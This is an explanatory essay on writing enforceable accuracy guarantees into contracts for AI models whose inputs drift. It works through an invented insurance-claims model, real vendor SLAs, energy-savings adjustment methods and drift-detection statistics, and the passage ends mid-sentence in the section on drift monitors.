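# Enforceable accuracy guarantees for AI systems whose inputs change

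## What an accuracy guarantee promises and how changing inputs upset it

An accuracy guarantee is a contractual promise that a stated share of an AI model's outputs will be correct, or that another error measure will stay within a limit. It is a kind of service level agreement (SLA), which sets a measurable level of service and the remedy for missing it. Buyers of online software have long negotiated SLAs for uptime, the share of time a service answers requests, and companies that hand decisions to AI models often want a similar promise about accuracy. These guarantees are hard to enforce because the inputs change after the parties sign, the true outcomes become known late or never, and the vendor often measures the accuracy.

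Take an invented vendor whose model sorts 20,000 insurance claims a month. For each claim the model decides whether the insurer can pay at once or whether an adjuster, a person who investigates claims, must examine it first. The vendor promises 95% accuracy. The model is right on 98% of simple claims, such as a cracked windscreen, and on 80% of complex ones, such as a crash between three cars with an injured passenger. At signing, 85% of claims are simple and 15% are complex, so overall accuracy is

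0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 80% = 95.3%.

That comes to 940 errors a month, and the promise allows 1,000. Then the insurer starts covering delivery fleets, and complex claims rise to 30% of the total. Nobody has touched the model. It still gets 98% of simple claims and 80% of complex ones right, but overall accuracy is now

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 80% = 92.6%.

Errors have risen to 1,480, so the insurer is getting 92.6% accuracy instead of the 95% it bought. But the vendor can truthfully say that its model is no worse on either kind of claim than it was on the day of signing.

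The vendor started with little margin. Each extra percentage point of complex claims lowers overall accuracy by 0.18 points, so accuracy falls below 95% once complex claims exceed about 16.7% of the total. The vendor would have to raise accuracy on complex claims from 80% to 88% to get back to 95% at the new mix. A change of mix can also hide a decline in the model's accuracy. If complex claims fell to 5% of the total, accuracy on them could drop from 80% to 38% without breaking the guarantee.

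### Why uptime is easier to promise

An uptime guarantee concerns failures that both parties can see as they happen. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, which covers access to Google's Gemini models, defines downtime as a period of at least five consecutive minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests return a server error code. The server issues the code when a request fails, and the customer's software receives it. Customers must report a missed target within 30 days and send log files or forfeit the credit, so disputes are possible, but nobody has to find out weeks later what the correct response would have been.

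Measuring accuracy also requires a label, the true outcome or correct answer used to score an output. For an insurance claim, the label might be an adjuster's finding after a full investigation. Until the label exists, a claim that the model sorted wrongly looks the same in the log as one it sorted correctly.

### Seven things the parties must settle

"95% accuracy" is therefore only the beginning of a guarantee. The insurer and the vendor have seven things to agree on:

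1. The metric. Plain accuracy gives the same weight to a bad claim that the insurer pays and a good claim that an adjuster examines for nothing. The insurer may care far more about one of these.
2. The covered inputs, meaning the cases over which the parties compute the figure. These could be all 20,000 claims, or only the types that existed at signing.
3. The source of labels. An adjuster's review, the final settlement and a court ruling can disagree about the same claim.
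4. The threshold. The parties might set 95% overall, or separate figures for simple and complex claims.
5. The measurer, who collects the labels and does the calculation. This could be the vendor, the insurer or an outside firm.
6. The time window. Suppose complex claims reach 30% only in December and stay at 15% for the other eleven months, with the same number of claims each month. The vendor misses a monthly guarantee in December, yet meets a yearly one with 95.1%.
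7. The remedy. The usual one is a service credit, a reduction of future fees. A buyer might also want a right to terminate.

An omission from the contract tends to favour whoever calculates the accuracy. For example, if the contract doesn't specify which inputs are covered, the vendor can leave out the fleet claims and report a figure above 95%, and the insurer has no agreed wording to support an objection.

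### Three kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model handles. X stands for the model's input, here the claim file, and Y for the correct answer, here "pay" or "examine". P(X) describes how often each kind of file appears, and P(Y) describes how often each answer is the correct one. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given file.

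In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The delivery fleets are an example, because the right answer for any particular file is the same as before, but more of the files are hard.

In label shift, P(Y) changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, if more garages begin to pad their repair bills, the share of claims that need examining might double from 10% to 20%. Padded claims look the same as before, but there are more of them. By Bayes' rule, a file that once had a 30% chance of needing examination now has about a 50% chance, and a model tuned to the old frequencies will let through too many claims that need examining.

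In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the right answer for the same input is different. For example, if the insurer stopped covering water damage in empty houses from 1 July, paying a claim that the model rightly paid in June would be an error in July. If the new rule reversed the correct answer on 4% of claims, and the model had been as accurate on those as on the rest, overall accuracy would fall from 95.3% to about 91.7%. The July claims could look exactly like the June ones, so the insurer would need labels to detect the fall.

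Real changes usually mix these types. If complex claims need examining more often than simple ones, covering fleets raises P(Y) as well as changing P(X). The distinction still matters for a contract because it affects who should bear the cost. The insurer chose to cover fleets and wrote the new water-damage rule, but neither party caused the padded bills. A clause that excuses the vendor for "drift" without defining it would excuse the vendor in all of these cases.

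### Accuracy, precision and recall

The choice of metric also determines which input changes hurt the vendor. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Precision is the share of claims sent to an adjuster that needed one. Recall is the share of claims needing an adjuster that the model sent to one.

Suppose that at signing 10% of claims need examining, that the model catches 80% of them, and that it needlessly sends on 3% of the others. It then misses 400 claims and sends 540 for nothing, which makes up the same 940 errors as before. Now let only the frequency of such claims change, as in label shift:

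| Claims that need examining | Missed | Sent needlessly | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 570 | 96.2% | 58.4% | 80% |
| 10% | 400 | 540 | 95.3% | 74.8% | 80% |
| 20% | 800 | 480 | 93.6% | 87.0% | 80% |

As padded claims become more common, accuracy falls, precision rises and recall stays the same. Recall is measured only on the claims that need examining, so it doesn't depend on how many there are. Precision rises because the model catches more bad claims while needlessly referring 3% of a shrinking pool of good ones. Accuracy is a weighted average of 80% on claims that need examining and 97% on the rest, so it falls as more claims need examining. It would rise if the model were more accurate on claims that need examining than on the rest.

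So the parties can reach opposite conclusions about the same month. If padding fell to 5% of claims, the vendor would report its best accuracy yet, while the adjusters would find more than four in ten of their referrals pointless. An accuracy guarantee is also easy to meet when padding is rare. At 5%, a program that paid every claim would be right 95% of the time and meet the guarantee with a recall of zero. A guarantee of recall alone is no safer, since a program that sent every claim to an adjuster would score 100%. A buyer who wants protection against both missed padding and needless referrals probably needs to put a limit on each.

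### What vendors promise

In *QoA4ML*, Truong and Nguyen (2021) proposed a format for writing model quality into service contracts. They tested it on a service that monitors equipment at mobile-phone base stations. They wrote the terms as data that a computer can check, for example a minimum accuracy of 80% for a model running on a small computer at the station and 90% for one running in the cloud. A short program compared the reported accuracy with the threshold and flagged each violation. The terms also set a minimum quality for the input data. When poor data caused a drop in accuracy, the system counted only a data violation, which attributed the failure to the customer.

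An experiment by Truong and Nguyen shows how quickly a mix of inputs can change. They trained a model on data from midnight to 2 a.m. to predict a station's electricity load. The model violated the accuracy term 2% of the time on data from those hours, 18% between 4 and 6 a.m., and 15% between 6 and 8 a.m. When they retrained it every two hours on the most recent data, the two later rates fell to 4% and 6%. The demonstration was small, and they had deliberately limited the training data so that violations would show up. They also compared seven commercial and open platforms and found that the contracts of Google, Amazon and Microsoft covered infrastructure and had no terms specific to machine learning.

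In 2026 the standard terms still mostly cover availability and latency, the speed of a response. Google promises 99.5% monthly uptime for the Gemini service, or 95% for models that it designates for shorter availability. If it falls short, the customer's only remedy is a credit of 10% to 50% of the monthly bill. For customers who reserve capacity, Google adds a speed target, such as 60 tokens (fragments of words) per second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and promises to exceed it in 99% of five-minute intervals. A wrong answer that arrives on time meets these terms. A claims vendor might well run its own model on Google's hosted prediction service, where Google Cloud's *Gemini Platform Service Level Agreement (SLA)* also sets uptime figures, 99.5% for custom models and 99.9% for several others.

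Other large providers make similar promises. In its SLA for online services, Microsoft (2025) promises 99.9% uptime for the AI models it hosts and a 99% rate of meeting speed targets on reserved capacity. For Copilot Studio, its tool for building chat agents, it counts a failure only when a system error prevents any reply. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits to a monthly uptime percentage. OpenAI offers 99.9% uptime to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance. Its premium-priced fast service has no latency SLA for GPT-6 Astra, though some enterprise customers may get credits for missed targets on GPT-5.6 and earlier models (OpenAI, *Fast mode FAQ*).

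Several vendors explicitly put the risk of wrong answers on the customer. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output". OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but declines to guarantee that the content will be accurate. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms warns customers not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. In its *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents*, commercetools, which sells software for online shops, promises 99.0% availability, which "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency". It also excludes changes in the behaviour of models that it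 buys from others.

That exclusion matters because a service can get worse without any drift. Dawson explains in *Your Cloud AI SLA Tells You Less Than You Think* that the provider may update the model without notice, change the software around it, or alter a default setting. Requests still succeed, so the provider owes no credit. If the claims vendor built its product on someone else's model, it could be promising the insurer 95% accuracy with no accuracy guarantee from its own supplier.

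Lawyers who advise buyers find this unsatisfactory, especially for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Vendors mostly sell agents on ordinary software terms, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026). The firm compares agents to outsourcing, where a contractor is responsible for the quality of its staff's work, and advises customers to ask for error rates and accuracy rates as service levels. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that parties already often negotiate accuracy thresholds for higher-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, but that service levels often cover process, such as data quality and prompt investigations, instead of guaranteeing outcomes. Some police contracts for gunshot detection include a numerical accuracy standard, and some sellers of customer-service agents guarantee a rate of resolved conversations.

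In the same standard SLA, Microsoft also guarantees the accuracy of its spam filter, though few people would think of this as a guarantee for AI. It promises business email customers that the filter will catch 99% of incoming spam (its recall) and will wrongly mark as spam no more than one legitimate business message for every 250,000 emails it processes. Microsoft measures the catch rate daily and pays a credit of 25% of the month's fee if the rate is below 99% for more than a quarter of the month, rising to 100% if it is below for the whole month. The customer supplies the evidence and accepts both that classifying spam is subjective and that Microsoft will estimate the catch rate in good faith.

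Microsoft's guarantees cover less than a reader might assume from the headline figures. They exclude email that is mostly not in English. Legitimate messages that end up in the junk folder don't count as false positives, though many users would notice that mistake first. The separate promise to block viruses applies only to those that widely used commercial scanners can already detect, so the customer bears the risk of new ones. The false positive ratio also depends on the mix of email. Microsoft divides false positives by all email, including spam, so if spam grew from half of a customer's email to three quarters, the ratio would halve without any improvement in the filter.

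## Choosing which inputs the guarantee covers

Microsoft can guarantee a specific level of performance for its spam filter partly because it chose which email counts. The insurer and the claims vendor must also choose which inputs their guarantee covers, and there are at least eight ways to do it. The choice largely decides who pays for drift. When the delivery fleets bring a month of 14,000 simple claims and 6,000 complex ones, the same model giving the same answers breaches some of these guarantees and meets others.

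### All live traffic

The obvious definition takes in every claim that arrives:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all claims that month.

Accuracy for the fleet month is 92.6%, so the vendor is in breach. The vendor bears the risk of every kind of drift, whoever caused it. The figure matches what the insurer experiences, and nobody can argue about which claims belong in it.

The weakness is that the insurer can put the vendor in breach by its own decision and then collect a credit. A vendor that anticipates this will promise less accuracy. To avoid a breach if complex claims reach 30%, it could promise only about 92%. At the original mix, accuracy on complex claims could then fall from 80% to 58% before the insurer had any remedy.

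### A frozen test set

The parties can instead collect a set of labelled claims before signing and compute the figure on those alone:

accuracy = correct answers on the test set ÷ claims in the test set.

On a fixed test set of 1,700 simple claims and 300 complex ones, the model gets 1,906 of 2,000 right, or 95.3%. Its score will stay the same every month until the vendor changes the model, even if the live claims change. The insurer therefore bears all the risk that drift in its claims lowers accuracy, but the guarantee protects it against a vendor update that makes the model worse.

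Japanese practice leans towards guaranteeing accuracy on known data. In its *Contract Guidelines on Utilizing AI and Data*, first issued in June 2018, METI, Japan's economy ministry, doubts that vendors can promise much about inputs a model has not seen, but accepts that a guarantee on known data can be reasonable if the parties set the test conditions carefully. It thinks the buyer should normally prepare and pay for the test data, because usually only the buyer knows which errors would hurt its business. The law firm Storia Law reports that clients find it hard to accept paying a large sum for AI software with no assurance. One option it suggests to them is a guarantee on evaluation data that the vendor did not use in training.

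A model that scores well in testing may be less accurate in live use. METI gives the example of a model that looks for scratches on a manufacturer's products. If the vendor builds and tests it with clean images, noise on the factory floor can lower its accuracy, so METI advises testing it again on site before launch.

Test sets also go out of date. Suppose the insurer's new rule on water damage in empty houses reverses the right answer on 4% of the test claims. If the vendor retrained its model to follow the rule, its score against the old answers would fall from 95.3% to about 91.7%, which would breach the guarantee. The parties need a procedure for replacing outdated answers.

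### A declared scope with exclusions

Here the parties list the kinds of claim that count, or the kinds that don't:

accuracy = correct answers on claims in scope ÷ claims in scope.

Suppose the contract covers private customers only, and fleets account for all the extra complex claims. About 3,500 fleet claims drop out of the calculation and the system scores 95.3% on the rest, so there is no breach. The vendor still bears the risk of drift among private customers, including a rise in padded repair bills. The insurer bears the risk on fleet claims, where no guarantee covers the roughly 700 errors a month.

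An exclusion works if either party can apply it from the claim file before anyone knows whether the model was right. Excluding "claims on commercial vehicle policies" works, but excluding "unusual or ambiguous claims" doesn't, because people tend to notice that a claim was ambiguous after the model got it wrong. A vendor that sorts claims at that point can reach almost any accuracy figure by excluding errors. Exclusions are common, and Richpanel, which sells customer-service agents, attaches some to its guarantee.

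A guarantee can also limit which errors it covers. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI has a trust problem*, a manager at Photoroom, which sells AI-generated product images, argues that a vendor can guarantee against an altered colour, a missing ingredient or a distorted shape, but not against a lighting angle the customer dislikes.

Even well-drafted exclusions can shrink a guarantee's coverage over time. In the fleet month the guarantee covers only 82% of claims, and every new line of business would reduce that share further. The insurer could ask for a minimum share, below which the parties must renegotiate.

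### A separate floor for each segment

Instead of one number, the vendor can promise one for each type of claim:

accuracy in each segment ≥ the floor for that segment.

If the floors are 97% for simple claims and 78% for complex ones, the fleet month causes no breach, because accuracy stays at 98% and 80%. The insurer bears the risk of changes in the mix of simple and complex claims, and the vendor bears the risk of any change within a segment.

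The mix of inputs can change within a segment. Suppose fleet crashes turn out to be harder than private ones and the model gets only 70% of them right. If they make up half the complex claims, accuracy on complex claims falls to 75% and the vendor is in breach even though the model hasn't changed. Splitting complex claims into "private" and "fleet" would return that risk to the insurer.

But finer segments need more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Available Guardrails* that a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of being certified as at least 90% accurate, if the test has at most a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a system. With fifty segments and the same overall risk of a wrong certificate, each segment needs 450 cases, or 22,500 in total, which is more than the insurer's entire monthly volume. If the true error rate were 9%,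 close to the 10% limit, each segment would need 13,407 cases.

### Live results reweighted to the mix at signing

The parties can also keep a single number but remove the effect of the changed mix. They measure current accuracy on each type of claim and combine the results using the shares at signing:

reweighted accuracy = Σ (share at signing × current accuracy), summed over the types.

For the fleet month this is 0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 80% = 95.3%, so there is no breach. The calculation is equivalent to counting each complex claim as half a claim and each simple one as about 1.21, which restores the original 17,000 simple and 3,000 complex claims. The insurer bears the effect of the change in mix, which leaves it with an actual accuracy of 92.6% that month. The vendor bears any decline in accuracy on either type of claim.

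Reweighting can fail in several ways. It corrects only for shifts among the types that the parties recorded. Padded bills look like ordinary ones, so if padding doubled evenly across simple and complex claims, accuracy would fall from 95.3% to 93.6%, and reweighting by type would not change that. A type that did not exist at signing has a share of zero, so if the parties record fleet claims as a separate type, those claims drop out of the calculation, as if the contract excluded them. A type that becomes rare gets a very large weight. If complex claims fell to 1% of the total, each would count fifteen times, and ten extra errors on them would lower the result by 0.75 points, more than twice the vendor's margin.

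### Weather-adjusted energy savings

Energy contractors have used this kind of correction for a long time. A contractor installs better equipment in a building and guarantees a saving, but energy use also depends on the weather. The usual reference for measuring the saving is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO) publishes. In EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted Principles* (2018) the general equation is

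savings = (baseline-period energy − reporting-period energy) ± adjustments.

Suppose an office used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before the work and 950 in the year after. The second winter was colder, and the old equipment would have used 1,100 that year. The contractor has therefore saved 150 megawatt-hours, which is the 50 shown on the bills plus an adjustment of 100 for the weather. EVO calls this a routine adjustment, and its *M&V Focus Issue #2* (2018) gives weather as the most common example. Analysts usually calculate the adjustment by regression, a statistical fit of past energy use against temperature.

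EVO also tells the parties to decide early whether to adjust to the conditions of the reporting period or to some other set, and notes that they may write the decision into the contract. For claims, the parties can reweight the result to the signing mix, or they can leave the result alone and move the target, which is similar to the more common practice in energy. At 30% complex claims the model's expected accuracy is 92.6%, so a target with the original 0.3-point margin would be 92.3%. The vendor meets both versions in the fleet month. But if accuracy on complex claims then slipped from 80% to 78.5%, the reweighted figure would be 95.1%, which still meets the original target, while the live figure would be 92.15%, below the moved target. The moved target gives complex claims the weight they have in the insurer's business now, so the insurer should probably prefer it when complex claims are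 becoming more common.

The two cases differ in a few ways. Neither party controls the weather, and both can look it up in public records, whereas the insurer chooses its customers and someone has to judge whether each claim is complex. The parties can read a building's energy use from a meter as soon as the period ends, but they can't measure the model's accuracy until they have labels. Cold days also predict heating use more consistently than a claim's complexity predicts how hard it is for the model.

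Even in energy, the method struggles with changes that are not routine. Contractors make non-routine adjustments to compensate for changes in a building that are unrelated to their work, and EVO's *IPMVP Application Guide on Non-Routine Events & Adjustments* treats such events as a key risk. The US Federal Energy Management Program's draft guidelines (FEMP, 2024) also separate routine from non-routine adjustments. Earni (2021) describes how COVID-19, an extreme case, skewed measured savings. An empty office uses less energy whatever equipment it has, and a weather regression cannot explain the drop. The arrival of fleet customers is probably also a non-routine change, unless the parties agreed in advance to adjust for claim type.

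### A floor for a bounded shift

The vendor can accept some drift and put a limit on it. The floor is then the lowest accuracy that any permitted mix would produce:

floor = 98% − 18 points × the highest permitted share of complex claims.

With complex claims capped at 25%, this gives an overall accuracy of 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80% = 93.5%. The vendor bears the risk of changes in the mix of claims up to the cap, and the insurer bears the risk beyond it.

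The fleet month, at 30%, is over the cap. If the guarantee lapses there, the insurer loses all protection in the month when it most needs it, and reclassifying a few hundred claims as complex could push a bad month over the cap. The parties can avoid this by reweighting to the cap whenever the live share exceeds it. The fleet month would then score exactly 93.5%, though a sensible vendor would set the floor lower to leave itself a margin. The flexibility also weakens the insurer's protection in ordinary months, because at the signing mix a 93.5% floor lets accuracy on complex claims fall to 68%.

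A cap needs enough test data behind it. A vendor that has tested its model on a few dozen complex claims doesn't know whether the 80% will hold at 5,000 a month. Plans for measuring energy savings have to address a similar problem. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Site-Level NMEC Guidance for Program M&V Plans* (2020) requires a "coverage factor", which describes how far the baseline data cover later conditions. A cap on the share of complex claims also doesn't protect against concept drift. The new water-damage rule, for example, would lower accuracy without changing that share.

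### A margin over a comparator

Another approach is to measure the model against something else that faces the same claims:

model's accuracy − comparator's accuracy ≥ the promised margin.

The comparator could be the insurer's own staff, who would sort a random sample by hand, or the previous model, running in the background. Suppose staff are right on 96% of simple claims and 76% of complex ones. At signing, they score 93.0% and the model scores 2.3 points higher. In the fleet month, they score 90.0% and the lead grows to 2.6 points, so the model still meets a promised margin of 2 points.

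The insurer bears any drift that hurts the model and the staff equally. If every claim became harder and both fell by 20 points, the model's lead would be unchanged and the insurer would have no claim against the vendor. The vendor bears drift that a competent alternative would have handled. If staff got used to fleet crashes and improved to 82% on complex claims, the lead would shrink to 0.8 points and the vendor would be in breach, because its model had failed to learn what people learned. That seems fair, but the insurer has to pay people to sort claims the model has already sorted, and their skills may fade if they do it rarely. Comparing against a previous model is cheaper, but that model can't learn the new rules either, so beating it proves less each year. A software buyer can at least keep the old system running, whereas energy contractors, who also compare against old equipment,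 have usually removed it and must estimate how much energy it would have used.

### Only the cases the system chooses to answer

Finally, the system can decline to answer when it is unsure and pass the claim to a person. The guarantee then needs two numbers:

accuracy on answered cases = correct answers ÷ cases answered

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases.

If the model could recognise every complex claim and pass it to staff, its accuracy on the rest would be 98% before and after the fleets arrive. But after they arrive, staff would have to sort 6,000 claims a month by hand instead of 3,000. An accuracy guarantee without a minimum coverage is close to worthless, since the vendor could meet it by answering only the easiest cases.

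Real systems are worse at recognising which claims they are likely to get wrong. Suppose the model declines only half the complex claims and gets 80% of the other half right. At signing, it answers 92.5% of claims with 96.5% accuracy. In the fleet month, it answers 85% with 94.8% accuracy, which breaches a 95% accuracy guarantee even though it declined twice as many claims.

Priye and colleagues test what happens to a statistical certificate in this situation. They use "precision" to mean the share of answered cases that are correct, not the share of referred claims that needed an adjuster. To certify a system, they draw a fresh labelled sample, count the errors among the answered cases, and compute the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that count. If that rate is within the target, the system may answer. If not, it must answer fewer cases or none. In most of their tests the target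 was 90% precision, meaning at most 10% errors.

The drift tests used CLINC150, a public collection of user requests that a model must sort by intent. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the available categories. The tests used five trained models and repeated the random division of the data 30 times for each. One group of tests raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. Another turned some confident correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged, which is concept drift.

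| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | None: keep the old certified policy | 75.3% | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, knowing the true change in mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweight, estimating the change | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept drift, 5% severity | Recalibrate on fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept drift, 10% severity | Recalibrate on fresh labels | Nothing certified | 0% |

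The old certificate became badly wrong under label shift. Reweighting with exact knowledge of the shift brought precision back above the target, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. A vendor would normally have to estimate the shift, and with estimates precision stayed below 90%. Reweighting cannot correct for concept drift, because the inputs look the same as before. New labels helped at 5% severity but cut coverage roughly in half, and at 10% the system could not certify any policy in any run. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% concept drift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

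These were controlled changes on one dataset, so the exact figures won't transfer to insurance claims, but the certificate failed for a general reason. The calculation assumes that the labelled sample is drawn at random from the same distribution as the cases the system will answer later, so it limits the error rate only on that distribution. When the distribution changes, the true error rate can change while the certificate stays the same. Priye and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only to the certification distribution.

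The same study also found that raising the precision target reduced the share of cases a system could answer by very different amounts for different systems. An AI agent that calls software tools could answer every case at a target of 70%, 79% of cases at 80%, and only 17% at 90%. A content moderation system could still answer 97% of cases at the 90% target. A buyer therefore learns little from a promise of 90% precision unless the vendor also states what share of cases the system will answer.

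### The eight forms in three bad months

Besides the fleet month, the table includes two other months in which something goes wrong. In one, a faulty update cuts accuracy on complex claims to 38% while they happen to make up only 5% of the total. In the other, the new water-damage rule reverses 4% of the right answers. The mix is normal that month, and staff follow the new rule but the model doesn't.

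| Covered inputs | Promise | Fleets arrive | Faulty update | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All live traffic | 95% | 92.6%, breach | 95.0%, met | 91.7%, breach |
| Frozen test set | 95% | 95.3%, met | 89.0%, breach | 95.3%, met |
| Scope without fleets | 95% | 95.3%, met | 95.0%, met | 91.7%, breach |
| Floor for each segment | 97% simple, 78% complex | 98% and 80%, met | 98% and 38%, breach | 94.2% and 77.6%, breach |
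| Reweighted to signing mix | 95% | 95.3%, met | 89.0%, breach | 91.7%, breach |
| Up to 25% complex | 93.5% | Over the cap | 95.0%, met | 91.7%, breach |
| Margin over staff | 2 points | 2.6 points, met | 0 points, breach | −1.3 points, breach |
| Answered cases only | 95% | 94.8%, breach | 96.5%, met | 92.8%, breach |

Four of the eight forms of guarantee, including the one that covers every claim, miss the faulty update, even though it is clearly the vendor's fault. Every form except the frozen test set counts the insurer's new rule against the vendor. Segment floors, reweighting and the staff comparison give a sensible result in two of the three months. To handle a rule change, the contract needs extra terms, such as a duty to give notice and a period for retraining.

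### Who should bear drift

Sellers and buyers disagree about what a fair division would be, and METI gives the fullest version of the sellers' reasoning. A trained model depends on live data following the same distribution as its training data, and it may stop working if the two differ widely. The buyer supplies the live data, so the seller can't control it. When the model errs, it is often hard to tell whether the training data, a setting or a bug was responsible. METI concludes that if the contract doesn't mention unknown inputs, it will often be difficult to infer a promise about them, so an error may not count as a breach.

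That leaves room for drift to count in some cases. METI would also consider the purpose of the service, the fee and the parties' technical ability. It says the nature of the technology does not dictate the terms, and suggests that the parties could tie payment to results.

Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026) gives heads of technology companies blunter advice. It tells them to write into client contracts that "behavioral drift" is a natural characteristic of AI systems and not a breach of a warranty or SLA. It also tells them to make customers check the output of critical workflows and to cap their own liability for decisions the system makes alone. Some people on the buying side accept part of this. In an American Medical Association article, a speaker named Gautney told health systems that when an AI agent is just starting to drift, "that's on operations", meaning the organisation's own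 staff.

Buyers have a good reply to Gartner. Gartner defines behavioural drift as real-world outputs moving away from the behaviour the seller tested, and its main concern is updates to the underlying foundation models. An insurer neither chooses nor sees those updates. A clause that used Gartner's definition would excuse the vendor for the faulty update in the table as well as for the fleets. Gartner also tells the same sellers to set acceptable performance ranges for every AI workflow and to monitor outputs continuously, so it evidently thinks sellers can watch for drift.

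METI reasoned in 2018 partly that users decide whether to act on each output, but this is hardly true of an insurer that relies on a model to pay thousands of claims a month. According to a note by the lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026), METI's newer guidance on civil liability distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that they rely on in place of their own judgement.

Buyers argue that the party able to fix the model should carry the risk. The vendor controls the model and its training, and may see the same drift at many customers. If drift is never a breach, the vendor has little reason to look for it, and many buyers can't look for it themselves. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor AI comprehensively. The oncologist Ravi Parikh told Scientific American that he believes several hospital algorithms weakened during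 the pandemic and that many institutions do not routinely check theirs. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a gap that appears after launch, when someone has to check for drift eighteen months later.

Some vendors agree with the buyers. The Photoroom manager argues that a company can guarantee outputs if it owns its image generator, evaluation model and repair process, and first tests the customer's actual catalogue. It would then regenerate a failed image or refund the credit. He is advertising his own company's approach, and the argument works best where someone can spot an error before delivery, as with a wrong colour but usually not a wrongly paid claim. He also concedes that vendors who build on other companies' models, a large part of the market, can't offer this guarantee.

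Vendors can answer that being able to retrain is not enough. Retraining on recent data sharply cut violations in Truong and Nguyen's experiment at mobile-phone base stations, but there the true electricity load was soon known. With insurance claims, the insurer holds the labels, and a vendor that must wait months for them can't fix much. Some cases are also harder, and no amount of retraining will make a system as accurate on fleet crashes as on cracked windscreens. A vendor that bears the risk of all drift has to charge every customer for the worst case or pay another insurer to take on the risk.

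Contract terms can narrow the dispute. Wiggin notes that a contract can oblige the supplier to run diagnostics, return to a stable version or reduce the harm when outputs deviate unexpectedly. The supplier then has to act on a decline, but not every decline is a breach. Buyers can also pay for upkeep. In the scenario for the Japan Patent Office's *利用契約書（AI）*, a model contract for using AI, a maker of care-home equipment asks a start-up to keep training its fall-detection model on new video to maintain accuracy. Without such terms, responsibility for this work is easily left unclear. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) finds that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly allocated. The Japan Deep Learning Association's handbook on AI quality in contracts, *契約締結におけるAI品質ハンドブック* (2021), describes the same problem in Japan, where negotiations stall over performance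 guarantees or end in disputes when accuracy disappoints after launch.

Dividing drift by cause seems fairer than assigning all of it to one party. The insurer should bear the change in mix that the fleets bring, through reweighting or a moved target. Only the vendor can retrain the model on the new water-damage rule, so the insurer might owe notice and a batch of labelled examples, and the vendor a retrained model within, say, 60 days. The vendor should answer for every update, including those from its own suppliers, because it chose them. Padded bills are harder to assign because neither party caused them. A bounded shift suits them best, making the vendor responsible up to an agreed level of padding, above which the parties renegotiate the price.

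## Detecting a change in the inputs

Before the parties can divide the cost of drift by cause, someone has to notice the drift. The labels that would reveal a fall in accuracy may be months away, but the inputs are available at once. Monitoring therefore often relies on a drift alarm, a statistical signal that recent inputs or outputs differ from those of a reference period. An alarm is fast and inexpensive, but it can go off when accuracy has not fallen and fail to go off when it has.

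### How a drift monitor works

Whoever sets up a monitor chooses a reference window, a recent window, a distance and a threshold. The reference window is a batch of past inputs, such as the claims from the month of signing. The recent window is the latest batch, such as last month's claims or yesterday's. The distance measures how much the two windows differ, and the threshold is how large the distance must be to raise an alarm.

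Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit-scoring model. The analyst sorts the cases into categories and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share ÷ reference share), summed over the categories.

The two factors always have the same sign, so any change in a category's share adds to the total, whether the share grew or shrank. PSI is zero if no share changed. To compute PSI for a quantity such as the claim amount, the analyst first divides its range into bands.

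The thresholds are conventions. In credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is usually read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and above 0.25 as a substantial change, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2.

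The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic suits quantities that have an order. For each value x, the analyst finds the share of cases at or below x in each window, F(x), and takes the widest gap:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|, over all x.

If 60% of claims were for less than £2,000 at signing and only 45% are now, the gap at that amount is 0.15. D is 0.15 if no other amount shows a wider gap. The usual test raises an alarm if a gap at least that wide would occur less than 5% of the time when nothing had changed.

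A third method trains a classifier, separate from the model that sorts claims, to tell old claims from new ones. The analyst mixes claims from both windows, labels each one "old" or "new", trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The score is usually the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen new claim as more likely to be new than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and suggests nothing has changed. An AUC well above 0.5 means the windows differ in some way the classifier could learn.

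A classifier can detect changes that a column-by-column test misses. In *Explanation Shift* (2023), Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues generated two inputs that were unrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new. With 50,000 cases in each window, KS tests on each input separately detected no change. Similarly, the share of insurance claims with multi-car crashes and the share with injuries could both hold steady while the two began to occur together far more often, which would mean more hard claims.

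### A quiet monitor in the month the promise fails

In the fleet month the mix moves from 85% simple and 15% complex to 70% and 30%. The PSI is

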